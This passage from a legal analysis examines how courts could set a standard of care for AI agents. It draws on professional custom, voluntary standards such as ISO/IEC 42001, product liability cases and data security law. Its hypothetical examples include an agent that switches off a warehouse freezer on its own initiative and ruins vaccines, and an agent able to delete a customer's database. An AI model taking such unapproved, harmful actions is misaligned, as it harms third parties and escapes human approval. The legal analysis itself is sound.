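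The judge also stopped three experts from telling the jury that blood banks as a whole had screened too little. Marcus Conant had treated thousands of patients with AIDS or HIV, Thomas Asher had thirty years' experience in blood banking, and Edgar Engleman ran Stanford University's blood bank. The judge told the jury to measure United Blood Services against others in its industry, and after a four-week trial the jury found in its favor.

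An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought blood banking lacked the defining characteristics of a profession. In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), the Colorado Supreme Court disagreed, because a state statute classed supplying blood as a medical service and screening it required medical expertise. The court still ordered a new trial, reasoning that even a profession should not be able to "set the measure of its own legal liability".

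The court presumed that professional custom was reasonable care, but a patient may rebut that presumption with expert testimony that the custom omitted readily available safeguards offering substantially more protection. If the jury finds the custom unreasonably deficient, it decides the case on all the evidence about what was possible at the time. Otherwise, it must accept the custom as conclusive. The defendant's compliance with the FDA's recommendations was only some evidence of care.

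Quintana could meet this test because plasma centres, which were part of the wider industry, had already adopted stricter screening. Their practice made it hard to argue that nobody could have done more with what was known in early 1983. At the retrial, the jury found the blood banks' standard deficient and awarded her more than $6 million.

Some courts elsewhere were less willing to let juries do this. In *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank*, another transfusion case, a California appeals court in 1992 deferred to professional practice and warned against "ad hoc judgments of a lay judge or lay jurors aided by hindsight".

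### Whether building AI is a profession

An AI company might argue, as the blood banks did, that a court should judge it only by the practice of similar companies, because its engineers are highly trained, the risks are new, and a jury would struggle to follow the technical evidence. Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) gives this argument its best academic support. Choi suggests that a customary standard may suit AI developers because their methods change quickly and a single test of reasonableness would be hard to apply to all of them. It would also require AI experts to describe their industry's practice in court, and developers would still be liable for conduct that everyone recognises as unacceptable.

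The Colorado court relied on a statute and on the medical nature of the work, and neither applies to AI companies. Nobody needs a licence to build or sell an agent, and no professional body can strike off an engineer for a careless release. There is also little agreed practice. Choi notes that software developers have argued for decades over what reasonable practice is, and that the US government admits in its AI risk framework to a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods".

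Choi treats this disagreement as a reason for deference, since courts defer to doctors partly because doctors disagree. But courts protect a minority of doctors only if it forms a recognised school with definite principles. A company whose rules on human approval change with each release would struggle to show that it belongs to one. Without settled schools, deferring to custom would nearly let every company set its own standard.

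The argument about jurors' ignorance also applies to only some questions. Jurors would need expert help to decide whether a developer trained its model well enough to resist malicious instructions, but they can understand without much help whether an agent should be able to delete a customer's database without asking. The Colorado court made a similar distinction when it said that some of a blood bank's decisions might depend only on business considerations that an ordinary person understands. A stranger like the owner of the flooded bookshop, who never chose the company, is also in a weaker position than a patient who can at least ask questions.

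For these reasons, a court will probably judge AI companies by ordinary reasonable care unless a legislature says otherwise. A court that did treat them as professionals might still follow Colorado and let claimants challenge the whole industry's practice. Hospitals and law firms that use agents are in a different position, because courts already judge doctors and lawyers by professional standards whatever tools they use.

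### Negligence by not using AI

Those professionals may face liability from the other direction. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind courts, but judges have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* by Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the new one.

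Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce's conclusion that a professional can be negligent by failing to use AI as well as by using it badly. For example, a court might criticise a radiologist for not using an AI system that is effective at finding cancerous tumours, especially if the decision not to use it does not withstand logical analysis. What counts as reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation, and courts will need expert evidence about it.

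Under *Bolam*, this risk grows gradually. As long as a responsible body of radiologists works without the system and can defend doing so, a radiologist who does the same is probably safe from a finding of negligence. As more hospitals adopt the system, fewer radiologists work without it, and their reasons get harder to defend.

Berz would require more than better average accuracy before obliging a doctor to use a tool, because some AI models in hospitals have missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries, and a system that does well overall may do badly for a minority of patients. In her view, the duty should arise only when institutions have validated the tool and doctors have enough information to judge when to trust it. This would shift some responsibility to the people who approve and supply such systems.

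A professional who uses AI must understand it well enough to supervise it, and the taskforce treats a lack of understanding as a sign of negligence. A doctor may therefore have to use a tool more accurate than she is and also be ready to overrule it. A patient who complains that the doctor did not use one must still prove that it would have changed the outcome. Clyde & Co point out that this may be difficult if nobody can reconstruct what the tool's output would have been.

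## How voluntary written standards are used at trial

Companies that build AI agents probably cannot claim the deference that courts give doctors, but they can point to voluntary written standards. These include the AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Auditors can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001. How much these standards would help in court depends largely on how judges have treated older standards for things like ladders, forklifts and cars.

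### A survey of 107 cases

Hurwitz and Lu reviewed 107 reported American cases on industry standards. They searched the Westlaw legal database for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability" and for the names of standards bodies, then kept the cases in which the court seriously discussed how much weight the standard deserved. Complying with a standard almost never settled the matter in the defendant's favor, and claimants rarely won just by showing that the defendant had broken one.

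The sample cannot show how often compliant companies win. The keyword search misses opinions that use other words, and the survey excludes unreported decisions. Judges also tend to write about a standard because the parties disputed it, so the survey probably misses cases in which a certificate persuaded someone to settle or not to sue.

ChatGPT 5.2 Pro did part of the article's analysis. Working from the article's case summaries and an outline, it looked for further patterns and wrote the first draft of the survey chapter and the chapter on AI, which Hurwitz then revised. The article describes checks on this work, such as asking the model whether it was making anything up, but at least one error remained in the published version, where a footnote combines the names of two unrelated cases. The descriptions of individual cases therefore need checking against the opinions before anyone relies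 on them. The central finding is safer because it matches the rule on custom that courts had followed for decades.

### What a standard can prove

A court may admit a standard for one purpose and refuse it for another. Parties most often offer standards to show breach or its absence. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance Co.* (2022), a federal judge in Georgia treated standards from ISO, the international standards organisation, as trustworthy evidence on whether the defendant had taken due care. Jurors could weigh them as "one of the factors", but the judge would not tell them that violating a standard was automatically a breach, as violating a safety statute can be.

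A hypothetical accident illustrates the other purposes. In March, an AI agent that controls a warehouse's refrigeration switches off a freezer to save power and ruins a tenant's vaccines. In September, a standards body publishes a standard requiring such agents to get a person's permission before switching off critical equipment. The tenant sues and wants to show the jury the standard.

The tenant could not use the September standard alone to prove what the industry knew in March. The Mississippi Supreme Court rejected a similar inference in *Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation* (2002), where a 1975 standard from the engineers' association IEEE could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974. Committee members must have understood the problem before they finished writing the standard, but others in the industry may not have. The tenant would need evidence from before March,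 such as drafts, incident reports or competitors' manuals.

The tenant has a better chance of using the standard to show that an approval step was feasible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack, Inc.* (2008), a federal appeals court let the claimants rely on an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standard that was newer than the machine in the case. They used its stability requirements to argue that a safer design had been possible, not to prove what the whole industry was doing at the time. The refrigeration company could answer that its software had no reliable way to pause for permission until the summer. That would be hard to argue about something as simple as an approval request, but easier to argue about a new method of detecting an agent's mistakes.

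Plaintiffs can also use standards to show false advertising. In *Herrera v. Sherrill, Inc.* (2023), a judge allowed expert opinions that the defendant had promoted its compliance with standards from ASTM, another standards body, without testing for it. The judge thought these opinions relevant to both negligence and breach of warranty. If the refrigeration company had advertised that it met ISO/IEC 42001 without doing the work, the warehouse that bought the agent because of that claim would have a good argument. The tenant, who probably never saw the advertisement, would have a weaker one.

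Compliance may help even a defendant who loses. Courts in the survey generally refused punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, when the company had met the relevant standards. Compliance tends to disprove that the company consciously disregarded danger.

### Who wrote it, when, and for whom

The judge in *Bhoodai* trusted the ISO standards partly because of how ISO develops them. An opponent can attack the way a standard was developed. In *Fayerweather v. Menard, Inc.* (2003), a Wisconsin appeals court noted that ANSI meant its standards for "voluntary use" and cited evidence casting doubt on whether the committee represented a broad cross-section of interests. A claimant could raise the same objection to an AI standard if most of the committee worked for AI developers.

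A rule written for one party may be poor evidence against another. Rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, bind employers, and several judges have refused to let claimants use them against the makers of machines. In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics* (2015), the judge rejected an expert's reliance on OSHA rules but accepted the same expert's analysis under standards from the mechanical engineers' society. Other courts have admitted OSHA rules that concern a product's own safety features. Excluding a standard can also help the claimant, as in an Ohio case where the manufacturer tried to prove misuse with a standard on the use of hammers. The court kept it out because jurors might have thought the injured user was bound to obey it.

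Lawsuits over agents will often raise the question of how much a standard proves against each defendant, since a claimant may sue the developer, the company that sold the agent and the deployer together. A standard on monitoring an agent's daily work is good evidence against a deployer that ignored alerts but weak evidence against the developer that trained the model.

Parties will also have to work out which version of a standard applied to which version of the agent on the day of the accident. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy Co.* (2022), a case against an electricity company, the experts analysed later editions of the electrical safety code. The judge found it odd that nobody had offered evidence of whether the equipment complied when the company installed it. This problem arose even with equipment that stays the same for years.

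### Getting past the judge with an expert

Jurors usually need an expert witness to explain what a technical standard requires, why it applies and whether the defendant met it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the US Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge must first decide whether the expert's method is reliable. The Supreme Court later extended this test to engineers and other technical experts. A judge can also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, and jurors might mistake an official-looking document for the law.

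An expert has to do more than name a standard. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corp.* (2001), the judge excluded an expert who listed the applicable standards in his report but never applied them. In another case, the judge was not convinced that ANSI had ever adopted the "design safety hierarchy" an expert attributed to it. But judges have admitted experts who cited no standard at all, leaving jurors to decide how much weight to give their opinions, and one judge let an expert use "equivalent" standards when none covered the product. Experts on AI agents may likewise have to use standards from cybersecurity or general software safety.

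This test can decide a case before trial. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels Management Corp.* (2012), a California appeals court upheld a pretrial judgment for the defendant because the claimant's expert had offered only a personal opinion that the standard should have been higher. Compliance was not a complete defence in law, but the claimant had no acceptable evidence to counter it. An AI company that follows a recognised framework may therefore benefit most when the claimant cannot afford a good expert.

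The two AI standards are awkward for experts on both sides because they mainly govern how a company manages risk. An expert could truthfully testify that the refrigeration company had assigned responsibilities, documented its tests and reviewed incidents without helping the jury decide whether its agent should have been able to switch off a freezer. Proving or disproving compliance will also require reviewing many internal documents.

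### Product liability: Pennsylvania and California

If courts treat an agent as a product, a claimant may sue under strict liability, and states disagree about whether the jury in such a case may hear evidence of compliance with voluntary standards.

Michael Sullivan was working on a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed and he fell to the ground. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place, and he argued that a user could accidentally turn them off the platform during normal work. The manufacturer, Werner, had an expert ready to testify that the scaffold met OSHA and ANSI standards, but the trial judge excluded the evidence. During deliberations, the jury asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told the jurors not to consider OSHA. When they asked to examine a scaffold, defence lawyers first covered its certification stickers. The jury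 awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the exclusion of the compliance evidence. In Pennsylvania, a seller is liable for a dangerously defective product even if it took "all possible care". Justice Mundy, who wrote the lead opinion, reasoned that compliance reflects the manufacturer's conduct and a standards body's opinion, which distract the jury from the product itself. A manufacturer can presumably still prove the features that make its product compliant, so Werner could have explained how the pins worked without saying that ANSI would have approved of them.

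Sullivan also claimed negligence but withdrew that claim at trial. If he had kept it, Werner's care would have been directly relevant, and the jury might well have heard about the standards. A claimant with a strong design case against a certified company therefore has a reason to drop any negligence claim.

This reasoning has limited authority. Only two of the other five justices joined Mundy's opinion, and two dissented. Justice Donohue agreed with the result in a separate Supreme Court of Pennsylvania opinion (2023), but thought the trial record was too undeveloped to resolve the legal question. The lead opinion also covers only the theory Sullivan used, which weighs a design's dangers against the cost of making it safer. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's note *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence*, only one other state excludes compliance evidence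 in design cases.

California admits evidence of industry practice for a limited purpose, under the 2018 ruling discussed earlier. In that case, William Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup on a wet mountain road and became quadriplegic. He argued that the truck was defective because Toyota sold stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help a driver keep control, only as an option. One of his experts estimated that including it would have cost Toyota $300 to $350 per truck. The jury heard that no manufacturer then made it standard on pickups, and found for Toyota.

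In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018), Justice Kruger explained that evidence of competitors' practice could bear on the feasibility and cost of a safer design, because competitors' separate decisions may reflect their own research. It could not bear on whether Toyota had behaved reasonably. Claimants can also use such evidence. The Kims told the jury that all the major manufacturers fitted stability control as standard to sport-utility vehicles, which the Kims argued were similar to pickups.

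The Kims objected that jurors would conclude that a truck must be safe if everybody builds trucks that way. Toyota's own market research gave the objection some support. It had found that pickup buyers cared about price and had little interest in stability control, so the feature's absence from other trucks may have reflected what customers would pay for more than what was safe. A judge can tell jurors to use the evidence for one purpose and not the other, but nobody can check whether they do.

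### A company's own policies

When outside standards are new and vague, the most specific written standard in a case may be the defendant's own. Violating it is not negligence in itself, but Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2006 Massachusetts case as support that a violation can be evidence of negligence if it increases the risk.

Internal documents can also undermine a defendant's claim that an outside standard does not apply to it. In *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck Corp.* (2013), a company's documents referred to OSHA and ANSI standards, which supported an inference that the company considered them relevant. In Kim's trial, the jury heard that one of Toyota's engineers had recommended making stability control standard equipment on the Tundra.

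AI companies produce a lot of this material, including test reports and system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Suppose the refrigeration company had a rule that its agent must ask before switching anything off, and an engineer's message showed that he or she had disabled the rule because the warehouse complained about interruptions. The tenant could use the rule and the message to prove that the company recognised the danger, had a working precaution and removed it for convenience. This would probably be stronger evidence than any international standard.

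However, a published policy does not usually create a legal duty to strangers. Courts often ask whether someone relied on the company's promise, or whether the company increased the risk by making it. In 2017 litigation over Syngenta's corn, where the claimants had suffered only financial losses, a federal judge in Kansas rejected the argument that the company had taken on a duty by adopting an industry policy.

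Lawyers may respond by advising companies to write vague policies, or fewer of them. But a company without detailed records will struggle to prove that it was careful, and its expert witness will have little evidence to draw on.

### Tesla and the levels of driving automation

A trial over a Tesla crash shows how a standard for automated systems can reach a jury. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down for his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was badly injured. Angulo and her estate took Tesla to trial in July 2025, claiming defective design and failure to warn. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* noted at the time that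 the company had never faced a significant finding of liability in a litigated Autopilot case.

Tesla wanted to rely on SAE J3016, a voluntary standard from an engineering society that sorts driving automation into levels. Tesla planned to argue that its cars were Level 2, meaning the driver remained responsible for supervising them. The claimants asked the judge to exclude the standard because Tesla did not use these terms with the public. Tesla had tried to exclude three of the claimants' experts, according to the court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

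In its *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let Tesla use SAE J3016. The judge thought the standard would help the jury because the claimants' own experts, the federal road safety regulator and other manufacturers had referred to it. SAE J3016 is a classification, not a safety test, so a car can belong in Level 2 and still do too little to keep its driver's attention. A company that sells an agent as "supervised" could make Tesla's argument, but it would face the same objection if its agent made supervision difficult.

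Despite the standard, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's Chinese-language report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). The jury gave no reasons, so the effect of the standard is unknown. It may have helped persuade jurors that Tesla bore only a third of the fault, but McGee's reaching for his phone could explain that on its own.

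Tesla asked the trial judge for judgment in its favour, a new trial or an amended award. By July 2026 the case was before a federal appeals court, where the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would make them about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

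### What to expect from early AI standards

Hurwitz and Lu predict that early AI standards will serve as evidence in court, not as safe harbours that protect a company for following a named standard. They expect experts to use NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 to explain what competent work looks like, and claimants to use them to show that a precaution was feasible. Their main reason for this prediction, as with new customs, is that these standards are based on little experience so far, whereas engineers wrote most railway and car standards after many accidents. They accept that legislatures could give compliance more force, and that judges facing an unfamiliar technology may be tempted to treat compliance with a well-known framework as good enough.

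The prediction is convincing about the law but less useful for guessing who will win. Evidence can decide a case when the other side has none, as in *Howard*, and a company with a certificate and several experts will often face someone with neither. Companies may also settle before an appeals court gives useful guidance on standards. Hurwitz and Lu note that this seems to be happening with lawsuits over the chatbot company Character.AI, several of which settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. Such settlements can lead companies to change their products, but they leave the next court with no ruling on whether the old practice was reasonable.

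## How data security acquired a standard of care

Data security, the protection of personal information from unauthorized access, is probably the nearest precedent for AI agents. The danger comes through software, attackers change their methods every few years, and Congress has never passed a general statute on what companies must do about them. Even so, over about two decades and with almost no contribution from juries, American law developed a duty of "reasonable" security that lawyers can describe in some detail.

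*The Duty of Data Security* (McGeveran, 2019) explains why courts have said little about what that duty requires. People whose data a company has lost often cannot show the kind of injury that federal courts require. Each has usually lost too little to sue alone, and judges may refuse to let them sue as a group. Those who get past these obstacles nearly always settle. The law professor Charlotte Tschider collected 163 court decisions on data breaches from 1993 to 2017, and by McGeveran's count fewer than two dozen discussed in any depth what the duty required. Regulators, card companies and banks had to define most of it.

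### The Federal Trade Commission's settlements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Its first data security cases relied on deception. In 2002 it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly and with Microsoft, accusing each of weaker security than it had promised. The FTC could not use that theory against a company that had promised nothing, so it came to rely more on unfairness. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The last condition resembles Hand's comparison of burden and risk.

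Nearly every company settled. In the usual consent order, the company admitted no fault and agreed to run a data security programme. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under this statute, but it can fine one that breaks a consent order. The FTC also published each complaint, which listed the company's alleged failings, and privacy lawyers studied these lists to learn what to avoid. It had brought more than 50 such cases by August 2015, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015).

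The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog have compared these settlements to common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. McGeveran agrees that they have grown into a recognisable set of rules, but points out that nobody argued the other side and no independent judge decided anything. The settlements are also hard to interpret, because if a complaint lists ten failings and the company settles, nobody learns which of them would have been unlawful alone.

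### Wyndham and LabMD

The FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham in 2012 without having issued any general rule on data security. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, allegedly exposing more than 619,000 payment cards and causing $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). Wyndham argued in court that the agency had no power over cybersecurity and had never given companies fair notice of what it expected.

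The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected both arguments in August 2015. It was reviewing an early attempt to have the case dismissed, so it did not decide whether Wyndham's security had been unfair (FindLaw, *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp*, 2015). On the question of notice, the judges asked only whether the company could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. A company is "not entitled to such precision as would eliminate all close calls", they wrote (quoted in JD Supra, *Third Circuit Not Hospitable to Wyndham*). The judges pointed to the FTC's 2007 guide for businesses and to its earlier complaints. Those complaints had bound only the companies that settled, but they now helped to show that other companies should have foreseen that similar conduct might be unlawful.

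Wyndham settled that December. It agreed to yearly audits against the payment-card industry's own security standard.

LabMD, a medical testing company, did better in court. In 2005 its billing manager installed a file-sharing program that exposed the medical information and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people, according to National Law Review's *Vague FTC Order Addressing Data Security Struck Down*. The FTC ordered the company to set up a reasonable security programme. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, assumed that LabMD's security had been unfair but threw out the order. An agency must state such orders with "clarity and precision", according to Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order*. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) reports that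 the court found the order demanded a complete overhaul but said "precious little" about how to do it.

The two decisions can be reconciled. Wyndham faced liability for past conduct under a general standard, as any negligence defendant does. LabMD faced an order about its future conduct, with penalties for disobeying it, so it needed to know exactly what the order required. After losing that case because its order was too vague, the FTC began writing more detailed orders that name particular safeguards, such as encryption and staff training. These orders also show other companies more clearly what the FTC expects.

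### From card contracts to state law

The standard in Wyndham's settlement, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), dates from 2004, when Visa, Mastercard and other card companies combined their separate security rules. It was voluntary, but a shop that wanted to take cards had little choice about following it. The card networks bind the banks that process card payments, and those banks bind the shops by contract. A shop that ignores the standard risks fines or losing the right to accept cards. Some of the rules are very specific, such as the ban on keeping a card's security code after the bank has approved the payment.

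Courts have disagreed about PCI DSS when banks sue over the cost of replacing stolen cards. McGeveran reads *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013), a federal appeals court decision, as accepting that the standard defines the duty of care within the card system. In 2017 a federal judge in Colorado refused to let a credit union recover in negligence from the restaurant chain Noodles & Company for violating the standard, because the loss was purely financial and the credit union had to rely on contract law. The contracts that made the standard binding could therefore also keep it out of negligence cases.

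Some states put all or part of the standard into statute. In 2007 Minnesota banned businesses from keeping security codes and certain other card data after a sale, and made violators repay banks for the cost of a breach. *Minnesota's PCI Law* (Graves, 2008) called this a small step towards a statutory duty of care.

Nevada went further in 2009 by requiring businesses that accept cards to follow the current version of PCI DSS, so the card industry can change Nevada's legal requirements by revising the standard. A business that complies is not liable for a breach unless its gross negligence or intentional misconduct caused it. Washington's 2010 statute made large card-handling businesses pay banks the cost of replacing cards if their carelessness led to a breach, but excused those that had passed a PCI DSS assessment within the previous year.

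### When similar banks set the test

Section 4A-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code makes industry practice part of the legal test for who loses the money when a thief impersonates a bank's customer. The Code is a model statute that states enact with few changes. Its drafters wrote Article 4A in 1989 for large electronic payments between businesses.

A bank normally bears the loss from an unauthorized payment, whether or not it was careless. It can pass the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides whether the procedure was reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and procedures "in general use by customers and receiving banks similarly situated", in the wording of the Arizona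 Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*. A customer that refuses a reasonable procedure, and agrees in writing to be bound by payments made under a weaker one, cannot later argue that the weaker one was unreasonable.

The drafters' official comments in the South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 251* (1996) justify having a judge decide the question on the ground that banks' procedures tend to be standardised and banks need to know what they must offer. A bank need not offer the best procedure, and a small country bank need not match a large city one, but a procedure below "prevailing standards of good banking practice" should fail. Custom counts for more here than under the ordinary negligence rule, since a judge must consider it and a procedure that falls short of it normally fails.

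Patco, a small construction company in Maine, paid its staff online every Friday, always from its own office and never more than $36,634.74 at a time. Its bank, Ocean Bank, had bought software that scored every payment for risk from 0 to 1,000. If a payment scored above 750, the customer had to answer personal questions. In June 2008 the bank began asking the questions for every payment over $1. This made them much less useful, because malware that records keystrokes could now capture the answers in any ordinary week, and a suspicious payment faced no more checks than an ordinary one.

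In May 2009 thieves used a Patco employee's password and answers to security questions to send $56,594 from the company's bank account to strangers. They used a computer the bank did not recognize. The bank's software gave the payment a risk score of 790, when Patco's usual scores ran from 10 to 214, but nobody at the bank reviewed it. Over the next week the thieves made five more withdrawals, for a total of $588,851.26. The bank blocked or recovered some of the money, and Patco lost $345,444.43.

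In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) notes that the bank's login technology fully complied with guidance that federal banking regulators had issued in 2005. But many community banks in New England used devices that generate one-time passwords, and the others commonly had some way of checking unusual payments. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients with the same software had added some such measure. The court stressed that it was faulting the bank's failures taken together, not any single one. It also dismissed Patco's negligence claim because Article 4A already set the duty of care. The parties settled later that year, and the bank repaid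 the loss with interest.

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, lost $440,000 in March 2010 when a thief used an employee's stolen login to wire it to Cyprus. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered "dual control", under which a second employee had to approve each payment. Choice had declined dual control and signed a waiver. Four months before the theft, after a warning about online fraud, Choice asked whether the bank could limit foreign transfers. The bank could not, and recommended dual control again. Choice declined again, explaining that often only one person was in the office.

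In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit ruled that Choice had to bear the loss. Both sides accepted the 2005 guidance as a measure of reasonable practice. The bank's expert acknowledged that thieves had since learned to defeat the kind of login the guidance recommended, and the judges treated dual control as the bank's response to that newer threat. They rejected Choice's argument that a person at the bank had to review every payment. The bank, which had about 400,000 checking accounts and handled tens of thousands of wires, claimed that such reviews were impracticable, and Choice had no evidence to the contrary.

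By the time of these thefts, following the 2005 guidance was no longer enough. Regulators had advised banks to adjust their security as threats changed. BancorpSouth had offered a newer precaution, while Ocean Bank had bought good software but ignored its warnings.

New York has since narrowed what counts as a security procedure. From June 2026, requiring a payment order to come from a known email address, IP address or telephone number is not enough by itself, under the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025). A federal statute protects consumers differently, and Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) describes a dispute over whether that statute covers some wires consumers order online.

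### How far the separate rules agree

McGeveran compares fourteen sources of security obligations, seven from public bodies and seven from private ones. The public ones include the FTC's settlements, federal rules for health care and finance, and state statutes. The private ones include PCI DSS, a cybersecurity framework from NIST, a professional certification, and the conditions that insurers set. He argues that they all describe much the same duty. The health and finance rules, for example, both require a company to identify its risks, adopt safeguards against them, control its contractors, and scale the effort to its size. McGeveran calls the claim that the duty is unknowable "balderdash". He expects courts to borrow from these frameworks if more lawsuits reach the question of reasonable care.

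Hurwitz disagreed in *Response to McGeveran's The Duty of Data Security*, arguing that the standard McGeveran had found was subjective and gave companies no clarity. Tschider's *Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty* also argues that organisations may not know which practices a court will accept, even when they assess their risks regularly.

McGeveran is convincing about the outline of the duty. A company that reads these sources will know that it needs a security programme and roughly what the programme should cover. The sources are less helpful for specific decisions, such as whether a small bank in 2009 needed staff to review high-risk payments. The First Circuit answered that question partly with evidence about neighbouring banks that Ocean Bank would have had to collect itself.

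### Ohio's safe harbour

Ohio gave companies a legal incentive to adopt one of these frameworks. Its Data Protection Act took effect in November 2018 and was the first state law of its kind, according to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses*. A company qualifies if it keeps a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework. It then has an affirmative defence, which it must prove, against tort claims that poor security caused a data breach. The list includes several NIST documents and, for the companies they cover, the federal health and finance rules (Goering Center, *Ohio’s new data protection act*, 2019). PCI DSS counts only in combination with another framework. Locke Lord (2018) reads the act as implicitly recognising that compliance with these norms is reasonable security.

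The act does not oblige anyone to adopt a framework. It partly addresses outdated standards by giving companies one year to catch up when a listed framework changes. That does not help if the framework keeps a bad rule, as official guidance on passwords did for years.

The protection may be weaker than the name suggests. The text does not specify what effect the defence has at trial. The Akron Legal News reported that Kevin Bacon, a state senator who sponsored the bill, agreed that it was not really a safe harbour and expected later legislation to fix weaknesses that came up in court. The law firm ZwillGen notes that NIST has no standard certification process, so a company may struggle to prove it conformed.

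No court appears to have applied the defence in a reported ruling. One likely reason is that defendants usually have arguments that cost less to make, such as that the claimant suffered no real loss, and most companies would settle before paying to prove conformity.

Several states followed Ohio, including Utah and Connecticut in 2021, Iowa in 2023 and Texas in 2025. Connecticut and Texas protect companies only from punitive damages, and Texas limits the protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Some legislatures have since put similar defences into AI statutes.

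### What carries over to AI agents

Some of this law already covers agents. If an agent publishes a customer database it was supposed to tidy up, the company has a data breach, and the existing rules apply. The FTC's power over unfair practices also applies regardless of the technology. The FTC could settle with an agent company over careless permissions, and under the reasoning in *Wyndham*, its complaint would help put competitors on notice. The first few settlements could therefore have a lot of influence, even though their terms would be only what one regulator asked for and one company accepted, perhaps with little evidence that the measures work.

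The bank cases are most useful on human approval. Dual control is a human approval step, and *Choice Escrow* suggests that a company selling agents to businesses would be in a strong position if it offered a workable approval step, explained the risk, and kept the customer's written refusal. *Patco* shows the risk of steps that treat every action alike. Suppose a purchasing agent asks its user to approve all 200 orders it places each day, from paper clips to a $40,000 machine. Its software marks the machine as unusual, but the request looks like all the others, and the user approves it out of habit. The problem in *Patco* was stolen answers, not habit, but the argument against the seller would be similar, because the seller had the information to single out the dangerous order and did not use it.

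Section 4A-202 would be hard to copy for AI agents. It covers one kind of transaction between two businesses with a contract, in an industry with fairly standard procedures. The bank starts out responsible for the loss, which gives it a reason to offer good security. A person harmed by an agent normally has to prove that someone was careless. That person may also be a stranger, like the owner of the flooded bookshop, who never had the chance to accept or refuse an approval step. Agent companies have no equivalent of the card networks, which could impose one detailed standard on millions of shops by contract. The networks might do something similar for agents that buy things with cards, but not for agents that delete files or cancel repairs.

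Data security also had more time to develop a standard of care. Seventeen years passed between the FTC's first settlements and McGeveran's article, and in that period attackers used many of the same methods against thousands of companies. Nobody yet has a comparable record of which precautions fail for AI agents.

Courts may nonetheless say more about agents than they did about data security. Victims of data breaches have struggled to prove that they lost anything. A patient who misses treatment or a shopkeeper whose stock is ruined because of an agent's error would not have that difficulty, so more cases about agents could reach a ruling on what reasonable care required.

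## How law, contracts and insurance can make AI agent standards binding

A legislature can write a voluntary standard into a statute or reward companies that follow it. An insurer can make following the standard a condition of coverage, and a customer can require it in a contract. None of these routes requires a court to approve the standard first, but some don't help people an agent has harmed.

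### Negligence per se

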